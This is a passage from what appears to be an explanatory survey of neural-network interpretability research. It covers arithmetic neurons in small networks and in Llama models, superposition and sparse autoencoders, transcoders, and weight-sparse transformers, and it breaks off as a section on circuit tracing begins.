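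They accept that networks can compute these sets in different ways, so their claim is compatible with both clocks and pizzas. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two supposed algorithms use the same hidden representation. They took trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues and, for one frequency in each, plotted the weighted sums that the hidden units receive before ReLU. In both the clock and the pizza network, these sums formed a flat disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. Equal phases produce this disc, whereas independent phases produce a doughnut shape in four dimensions, which the researchers found in a network that received its two input codes side by side. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

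This result weakens the case for two algorithms but does not settle the question, because it compares the inputs to the hidden units, while Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in the final logits. The outgoing weights and the balance between frequencies could still make networks with similar hidden layers behave differently. Whether such networks use different algorithms also depends on how detailed the definition of an algorithm should be. Both sides agree that the hidden units compute waves of a few frequencies.

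### Whether a wave counts as a concept

A single unit in Gromov's network is a poor candidate for a concept, because its activation mixes the wave in a + b with waves in 2a, 2b and a − b, and it responds to many sums in varying degrees. The group of units that share a frequency is a much better candidate. A linear probe can decode the wave in a + b from the group, and in Nanda and colleagues' network, removing the corresponding frequency makes the answers less accurate. The wave is therefore an intermediate concept, because it is a property of the input that later units use. Its representation is distributed across the group but orderly, since most units belong to only one group.

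Some waves correspond to familiar properties of numbers. If p is 12 and k is 6, the wave alternates between 1 and −1, so it shows whether a number is even. With k = 4, it repeats every three numbers and encodes the remainder on division by 3. With p = 113, no frequency matches a remainder of this kind, so the wave can only be described as giving a number's position on a circle. Someone who tested the neurons against a list of ordinary properties, such as "even" or "above 50", would probably have concluded that the neurons meant nothing.

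What researchers find in a network can depend heavily on which concepts they test for, as modular multiplication shows. Gromov's network could learn this task too, but he found no formula for the weights. Later researchers reported that networks needed waves of every frequency, which suggested a messier method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the method looks messy because the numbers are listed in the wrong order. If they are listed as successive powers of a suitable number, multiplying them becomes adding their positions. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Counting from 0, 3 is at position 1 and 5 is at position 5. These positions add up to 6, which wraps around to position 0, where 1 is, and 3 × 5 = 15 does leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. When the paper used this ordering to analyse a transformer trained to multiply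 modulo 113, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups.

### Feed-forward neurons as keys and values

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their feed-forward neurons also do many other things. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a feed-forward layer works like a memory of keys and values, which is a common way to interpret these neurons. A neuron's incoming weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the text, such as a topic or a short sequence of words. Its outgoing weights are the value, which promotes certain words as continuations. The group's 2022 paper developed the idea of values further, describing how the layers build a prediction by promoting concepts in the vocabulary.

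Many keys match to some degree at the same time, and the layer adds up their values, whereas an ordinary memory looks up one entry. A neuron that weakly promotes 500 numbers can therefore help to select one of them if other neurons promote different sets.

### Neurons that each narrow down the answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this reading to study how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly report on Llama3-8B, which has one token for each whole number up to 1,000. By copying activations between prompts, they found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. When they kept about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers and set the others to their average activations,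 the right answer kept most of its score.

Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One in layer 24 was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal operands. Neurons that responded to only one operand often wrote information for later layers instead of promoting answers directly.

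A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such neurons could find 226 − 68 = 158. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. The total for 158 is 3, and the next-best numbers, such as 168 and 161, get 2. As in the table for p = 7, only the right answer belongs to every set, so the neurons can find it together even though none computes the whole subtraction.

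Nikankin and colleagues labelled the neurons automatically by comparing the prompts that activated a neuron most with the prompts that fitted a proposed rule. They accepted a label if the overlap exceeded 60%. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons for each operator followed at least one rule. The threshold allows neurons that fit their labels only roughly. People also drew up the list of rules after looking at plots, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

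Two ablation experiments tested whether the labels matter. The first removed all the neurons for one rule, such as "the first number is even". Accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and for most rules it fell less on prompts that did not fit. A partial drop is expected if several rules support each answer. The second experiment removed neurons belonging to the various rules that a chosen prompt fitted. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules the prompt did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training examined.

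Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. The mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of rules. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models add using a "bag of heuristics" rather than by following a robust algorithm or memorising individual sums.

### The same neurons in words and code

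The name "arithmetic neuron" would be too broad if these neurons mattered only for prompts written with symbols. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested this in three Llama models by presenting the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The researchers ranked neurons by importance for each format separately, then kept the top-ranked neurons that all three formats shared. For addition and subtraction, taking about the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer before finding this overlap was enough to preserve nearly the full score of the right answer. Removing only the shared neurons lowered that score sharply, while removing random neurons had little effect.

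Naganna and colleagues also looked for calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in words or code but wrong in symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same neurons and that failures occur when those neurons are in the wrong state.

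The experiment shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer across formats. It is weaker evidence about what goes wrong in the failed runs, because the copied activations come from a run that had already computed the right answer. The original fault could lie earlier, for instance in attention heads that fail to move the right numbers to the last position.

The neurons' labels were also less stable than their importance. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats. The share ranged from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Most of the others kept some of their labels. A neuron that fits several rules can easily gain or lose a label when its fit to one of them is near the 60% threshold, so part of this variation may come from the labelling method.

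### Twenty-eight neurons that add in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The paper reports that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle, but the model does not answer by moving six steps around it, as the clock algorithm would.

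To show this, they looked for a few directions in the residual stream that carry a quantity such as the starting month. They tested these directions by swapping the activations along them between two prompts and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping the starting month worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work almost perfectly. The two inputs therefore seem to combine in that layer.

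Copying the activations that held the result of a month question into an ordinary addition prompt made the model output a number, never a month. For "six months after August" it tended to give 14. The method also showed where some of the model's mistakes occurred. The model failed to name the month twenty months after October, but the copied activations often produced the correct sum, 30, so in those cases the error came after the addition, when the model converted the sum to a month.

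A probe could decode the circle of months, but the network did not use it for the addition. The probe found the circle at the word "August" in every layer, but at the last position, where the addition takes place, it found it reliably only from about layer 22. In layer 18, the researchers instead found waves in the sum that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. These periods suit decimal numbers and have no special connection to 12 months or 7 weekdays.

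Feucht and colleagues then selected neurons by their outgoing weights instead of by what activated them. In layer 18, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that write mainly to the directions carrying the sum. These neurons fall into groups by period. For example, a neuron whose activation repeats each time the sum increases by five also writes to the directions for the wave of period 5. The 28 included every neuron important for months and weekdays, and all but one of those important for hours. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used a different ranking method and recovered 60.7–93.3% of the neurons Feucht and colleagues selected for the various tasks. They separately found a group of eight neurons for addition.

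The table gives the model's accuracy after interventions on layer 18. Months, weekdays and hours cover steps of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
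| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

Setting the neurons to zero removes their information, but the network can still get some answers right using other layers. Reversing their signs causes more errors because it supplies wrong information by shifting each wave half a cycle. For example, a wave of period 10 that pointed to a final digit of 4 now points to 9.

Llama-3.1-8B uses gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums. For the month, weekday and hour questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons depend on one input mainly through the first sum and on the other mainly through the second. In one neuron, the first sum is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. Their product is large when both conditions hold, in which case the total also leaves a remainder of 1. Gated neurons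 can directly form the kind of product that Gromov's units had to obtain by squaring.

The network uses several neurons to represent each wave and combines several waves to identify the sum. For 18 + 4 = 22, the wave of period 10 indicates a final digit of 2, and the wave of period 20 narrows this to 2, 22, 42, 62 or 82. The wave of period 50 allows only 22 or 72, and only 22 is in both lists. Short periods help separate neighbouring numbers, which have almost the same value on a long wave. When the researchers removed just the two neurons for period 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighbours of the opposite parity.

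Changing the waves directly worked less well than removing the neurons. To steer the model towards a chosen sum, Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times as strong as usual, and the results still varied considerably between prompts. They studied only one model in detail and did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The same neuron can be described as part of a bag of heuristics or as part of a general mechanism for addition. A neuron that computes a wave of period 5 is most active on sums that leave the same remainder when divided by 5, so Nikankin and colleagues' procedure could label it as a remainder detector. A neuron that computes a wave of period 100 stays highly active over a long run of consecutive sums, so it would look like a range detector if all the sums in a test were below 100.

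The studies also differ in scope. Feucht and colleagues explain 28 neurons in one layer, for operands up to 100. Nikankin and colleagues examined 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers of a closely related model, for four operators and results up to 1,000. They had already argued that waves were only part of the mechanism, citing earlier work that found waves in models with extra training on addition.

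All six periods of the 28 neurons divide 100, so their waves are identical for 14 and 114. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "six months after August" into addition prompts, the model sometimes answered 114. In normal addition, the model must get the hundreds from another source, possibly neurons that detect ranges of results. Keeping only the 28 neurons in layer 18 caused errors mainly when both operands were large, which also suggests that the set lacks neurons for larger scales.

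The two accounts disagree mainly about how organised the neurons are. "Bag of heuristics" suggests a collection of unrelated rules, whereas the 28 neurons divide neatly by period and write to separate directions for each period. The 28 neurons are also used for months and weekdays, but this doesn't settle the question, since the neurons labelled as heuristics also work across symbols, words and code. The model's mistakes don't settle it either, because a sum of only a few waves leaves small margins between neighbouring answers, so weak contributions would cause errors under either account.

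A more informative test is whether the range detectors are really parts of long waves. A wave that is high from 150 to 180 has a period of about 60, so it should be high again from about 210 to 240. The neuron in layer 24 responded to the first range, and Nikankin and colleagues report no such repetition. That neuron was found in subtraction and in a later layer, so it doesn't contradict the evidence for waves in layer 18. But it suggests that the model combines waves, which identify the last digits precisely, with separate neurons that indicate roughly how large the answer is.

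## A layer with more concepts than hidden units

The arithmetic neurons in Llama were fairly easy to label because researchers tested them on arithmetic. On ordinary text, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A direction proposed to represent a single concept is called a feature.

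### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network that shows when superposition pays off. Its input x lists the strengths of five features. Each is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to pass these five numbers through two hidden units and then rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

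Each column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i in the two-dimensional hidden space. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Before the bias and the ReLU are applied, each feature i contributes xᵢ(wⱼ · wᵢ) to output j. If the directions have length 1, feature j contributes exactly xⱼ to output j, and the contributions from the other features are interference.

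With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the best solution found arranges the feature directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144°, so the dot products are cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and there is no bias. The five totals are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative totals to zero, which leaves a squared error of 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19.

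The table compares the pentagon with two simpler arrangements. It gives the squared error when one feature is active with a value of 1, averaged over the five features.

| Arrangement | Features stored | Error with ReLU | Error without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two pairs of opposite directions | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.19 | 1.5 |

Storing two features in perpendicular directions causes no interference, but the network loses the other three entirely. The pentagon keeps all five but causes a little interference. This works only because ReLU removes negative interference. Without ReLU, each extra feature adds more error than it removes, so a linear network never gains from superposition.

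Training also reduces the remaining interference. With a bias of −0.2 and directions whose squared length is 1.2, a feature at 1 still gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, but its neighbours now receive 0.37 − 0.2 = 0.17 instead of 0.31. But weaker values come out too low. A feature at 0.5, for example, gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The arrangement depends on features rarely being active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at 1, their directions sum to a vector pointing towards feature 2. Without a bias, the network then outputs 0.19 for each of those two features and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. If all five features are at 1, their directions cancel and every output is zero. Among inputs with any active feature, about 90% have exactly one when each feature is active 5% of the time, compared with 16% when each is active half the time.

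The trained networks behaved accordingly. When the features differed in importance and were always active, they stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was active 20% of the time, the networks stored four in opposite pairs, and at 10% they stored all five as a pentagon. The pentagon's advantage over opposite pairs is small, as the table suggests. Making one of five equal features about 2.5 times rarer than the others was enough for the best solution to leave it out and store the other four in opposite pairs.

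Larger layers have room for many more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even so, a large layer may not represent every concept. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap but some features are missing, from full representation, in which every feature has a direction. Elhage and colleagues caution that the neat geometry may be partly specific to their toy model.

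### Polysemantic units without superposition

Superposition makes units polysemantic. If the first hidden unit of the toy network lies along feature 1, its weights from the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all of them. Units can also be polysemantic for other reasons, so polysemanticity alone does not show that a layer uses superposition.

The simplest reason is that features may not correspond to individual units. Suppose "cat" produces the activations (2, 1) in a layer of two units, and "car" produces (1, 2). Both units respond to both features, but there are only two features in the two-unit layer. Outgoing weights can recover them exactly, as (2h₁ − h₂)/3 for "cat" and (2h₂ − h₁)/3 for "car", even when both are present. In superposition, weighted sums cannot recover every feature exactly.

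Bricken and colleagues give a second reason, based on how language models are trained. In a simple example, four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but splits its probability among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words. The loss is then lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

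The researchers hoped to prevent superposition by training models in which few neurons are active at once. But the neurons remained polysemantic even when they typically activated alone, so the researchers turned to decomposing the activations of an ordinary trained model.

### Decomposing 512 neurons into 4,096 features

Their model was a transformer with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer of 512 ReLU neurons. To look for features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the neurons' activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Writing a for the 512 activations at one position in the text, the autoencoder computes

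f = ReLU(E(a − c) + e)

â = Df + c

and training minimises the average over many positions of

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here E and D are weight matrices, c and e are biases, and fᵢ is the activation of feature i. Column i of D is the feature's direction dᵢ, which always has length 1. The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activations that are large or not sparse, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

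Suppose, for example, that two neurons have activations (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 of the third, for a penalty of 5λ. The penalty therefore favors the third direction alone, which uses one feature instead of two. If the directions could be of any length, the autoencoder could bring the penalty close to zero by lengthening them and shrinking f.

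Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. Of its features, 168 were never active on 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues left out both groups when they compared the features with neurons.

One of the researchers scored a sample of the remaining features and some neurons without knowing which were which. The scores, out of 14, depended on how well a proposed meaning fitted both the text that activated the feature and the words it promoted. The examples covered the full range of activations, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when only its strongest responses are shown. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the scorer could not suggest a meaning. The sample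 was fairly small, at 162 features and neurons, but features also did better in an automated test. When the language model Claude wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which words the feature promotes, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

### From Arabic script to the next token

One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it above 5. The class for the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined was about as rare, but more than 99% of the images that strongly activated that unit showed something else.

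The Arabic feature is spread over many neurons. Its direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 of them, and the three largest by that measure are negative. The neuron whose activity best tracks the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. This mixture makes sense under superposition because a text is seldom in two languages at once, so the features would rarely interfere.

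To see what the feature does to the output, we can put the decomposition into the formula for a feed-forward layer. The layer adds W₂a plus a constant to the residual stream. Replacing a with its reconstruction turns this into

f₁(W₂d₁) + f₂(W₂d₂) + … + a constant

Feature i therefore adds fᵢ(uₜ · W₂dᵢ) to the logit for token t, ignoring the final rescaling step. As with neurons, this is the activation times the outgoing weight. The feature's outgoing weight combines the neurons' outgoing weights, using the coefficients of the feature's direction. For example, if the direction has coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8 on two neurons, whose weights to some token are 2 and −1, the feature's weight to that token is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. At an activation of 5, the feature raises that token's logit by 2.

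For the Arabic feature, most of these weights are near zero, but a separate group of tokens, those used to write Arabic characters, has large positive weights. Subtracting the feature from the activations made the correct Arabic tokens less likely, and fixing it at its highest observed value made the model generate text that matched the label. These results are good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct activations, without information about their effect on the output. A second transformer trained from a different random start had a closely matching feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

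### How far to trust the features

The weighted sum is exact only if the reconstruction is exact. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructed ones, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and with the largest autoencoder it kept 94.5%. An exact account of a logit must also include the contribution of the reconstruction error, which has no label.

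An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On activations from real language models, autoencoders with parts frozen at random values did as well as fully trained ones on reconstruction, interpretability and tests that edit the model. A large enough set of random directions can apparently produce usable descriptions. The evidence for the Arabic feature is more specific, but testing one feature well provides little evidence about the thousands of others.

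The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many it is allowed. In the smallest autoencoder, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In the autoencoder with 4,096 features, this had become three features, an effect called feature splitting. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary readable text. The digit feature reflects how the model divides text into tokens. Adjacent digits are kept in the same token, so one digit token never follows another, and the feature predicts that the next token will not be a digit. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a short list of features summarises a longer one, which would make the exact number less important.

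Splitting is harmless if the parts have clear names, but a related problem, absorption, leaves a feature with unexplained exceptions. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If each has an activation of 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them can produce the same output with an activation of 1.41. Giving "short" this combined feature and switching the general one off therefore lowers the penalty by 0.59λ. Someone who reads the general feature's label, "starts with S", would then wrongly expect it to respond to "short".

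*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both effects with features for the first letter of a word. To detect splitting, it trained probes limited to a few of an autoencoder's features and checked whether allowing one more made a large difference. A second feature helped a lot for L but hardly at all for N. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more absorption, so increasing an autoencoder's size can improve its reconstruction but make its labels less reliable. A similar effect may explain why the Arabic feature sometimes stays off on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead.

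### Features found in untrained networks

If autoencoders find what a network has learned, they should do worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced the weights with random ones and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model then described each feature from examples and used the description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, these predictions scored similarly for trained and random networks. Scores fell to about chance when each occurrence of a word received a new random code, which removed any consistent link between words and activations.

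The explanation seems to be that a random network still passes on information about its input. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

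Bricken and colleagues had seen part of this in their one-layer model. After they shuffled its weights, the features' automated activation scores rose, because many features responded to single tokens. But the words these features promoted no longer fitted their descriptions better than chance. A score based only on what activates a feature therefore can't show that a network has learned it, and testing the feature's effect on the output is much more informative.

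### One word with two meanings

Another objection is that researchers may count a neuron as polysemantic when it is responding to a single word. For example, a neuron that is active in sentences about lenders and in sentences about riversides may be responding to the word "bank", if all the sentences contain it, rather than combining two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared pairs of sentences, varying whether the chosen words were the same and whether their meanings were the same. They used 407 words with several meanings and nine language models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

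In all nine models, the same word with different meanings produced more similar neuron activity than different words with the same meaning (0.117 versus 0.076 in the largest model). The effect weakened in later layers, as expected if the model gradually resolves which meaning applies. It also appeared in sparse autoencoders, where 18–36% of the features active on these words in each layer responded about equally to two meanings of the same word.

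These results show that word forms are a simpler explanation for some apparent mixtures of concepts. After allowing for word forms, Ait Hou and Hwa reclassified only about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic. Word forms don't explain the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. They also poorly explain one of Ait Hou and Hwa's own examples, an autoencoder feature that doesn't distinguish between meanings for 232 different words. The feature is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify a particular word either.

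The ablations give mixed support for the idea that neurons that distinguish meanings function differently from those that don't. Removing neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons selective for the other meaning, the corresponding changes were 0.55 and −0.10. But removing random neurons changed perplexity by −0.64 on the same sentences, so the second result could easily be noise.

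### Image networks and a theory of recovery

The Arabic feature was almost invisible in single neurons, but features may not have as large an advantage over neurons in other cases. Later work found that a language model's neurons can match autoencoder features on some tasks, and some researchers argue that networks are already interpretable without decomposition.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues developed an automated measure of how visually coherent a unit or direction in an image network is. By this measure, combinations of units were on average easier to interpret than single units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, asked whether different networks contain the same features, using linear regression to predict one image network's activity from another's. Replacing the neurons with autoencoder features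 generally improved the match, both between networks and between networks and brains.

For example, suppose two networks store the same five features as pentagons but in a different order around the circle. A linear map in two dimensions is fixed once it matches two of the directions, so it will generally misplace the other three. The networks would look different even though they store the same features. With five separate feature activations, one only has to match each feature in one network to the same feature in the other.

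Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, connect these findings in a three-step argument. First, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify represents the underlying properties of its data up to a linear mixing. Second, the mathematical theory of compressed sensing gives conditions for recovering many sparse properties from fewer mixed measurements. Third, since nobody knows the true properties of real data, people have to judge in tests whether the recovered properties make sense.

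An earlier version of the paper, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), illustrates the first step with pictures of an elephant and a pink ball. Adding a vision network's activations for the two pictures approximately gives its activations for a single picture of both. This also held for ten further examples, but not when the researchers added the pictures' pixels instead of the activations. For the third step, the paper describes a test in which people pick the odd word out of a group where the other words all have a high value on one dimension of a word code. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original codes and 71% with sparse ones.

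The first step assumes that no two combinations of properties produce the same activations and that the training task requires every property. Real networks may violate both assumptions, as Hinton's did when it left out the first person's sex. The second step shows that recovery is possible under the right conditions, but not that a particular autoencoder achieves it. The recovery rates of 7–9% on synthetic data suggest that autoencoders can fall well short of what is possible.

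### Imitating the layer's computation

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations, but not how the layer computes them from its input. In a model with many layers, this makes it hard to trace how earlier features affect later ones. A feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so these effects change with the input.

A transcoder replaces the whole feed-forward layer with a wider one that has few active units at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

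z = ReLU(Er + e)

T(r) = Dz + c

where r is the layer's input, and E, D, e and c are a new set of weights and biases. Training minimises ‖M(r) − T(r)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), where M(r) is the original layer's output. The equations closely resemble those of the autoencoder, but the autoencoder has the same activations as input and target, whereas the transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does to its input.

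Feature i in one layer contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) directly to the total input of feature j in a later layer, where zᵢ is feature i's activation, dᵢ is the direction it writes, and eⱼ is the direction feature j reads. The dot product is the connection's fixed strength, which depends only on the weights, and multiplying it by zᵢ gives the connection's importance on a particular text. If the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5 when zᵢ is 3 and zero when feature i is off. Contributions that pass through attention need a further calculation.

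In the first layer, a researcher can use the same idea to name a feature without looking at any text, by calculating how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "owsky", "chenko" and "zyk", which suggests that it detects mainly Polish and other European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. The difference is too small to favour either method, so the main advantage of transcoders is that their connections are easier to trace. However, a transcoder is a new network trained to give the same outputs as the layer. It could match the layer perfectly but compute those outputs differently, just as networks A and B gave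 the same answers to exclusive-or through different concepts.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid part of this problem by training a model that needs less disentangling. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units. Bricken and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt had limited the number of active neurons rather than the connections.

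The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only the circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in three steps:

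1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. A positive signal there raises the score for a double mark, and a negative one raises the score for a single mark.

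The first neuron determines where to look and the second determines the answer, so an intermediate concept can matter without favouring either output. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, few enough that Gao and colleagues think someone could find the circuit without starting from the task. They also found that some but not all of the components kept their single meaning on the broader training data.

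The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list in the code should close with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the circuit predicted behaviour that the researchers had not used to find it.

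*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of the ordinary models it tested.

For a fixed number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off between interpretability and ability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things.

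The researchers don't expect such models to match the most capable ones, so they tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model along with translators that convert activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single mark after a double one. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that the two models represent some of the same concepts, but the sparse model was trained to imitate the ordinary one, so the two may still compute those concepts differently.

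## Tracing Dallas to Texas to Austin through a language model's neurons

Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person would probably think of Texas, which isn't named in the question, and then answer Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. If it does use the state, Texas is an intermediate concept, and suppressing it should lead the model to name some other state's capital.

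Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They traced how learned features affected one another on the way to the answer, and could see and manipulate a stage that represented Texas. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, gives the usual reason for not working with neurons: they often mix many unrelated concepts. According to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of the findings.

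In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubted that neurons were so unsuitable. They looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without training any features. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so this approach leaves no unlabelled reconstruction error.

### Freezing the network for one question

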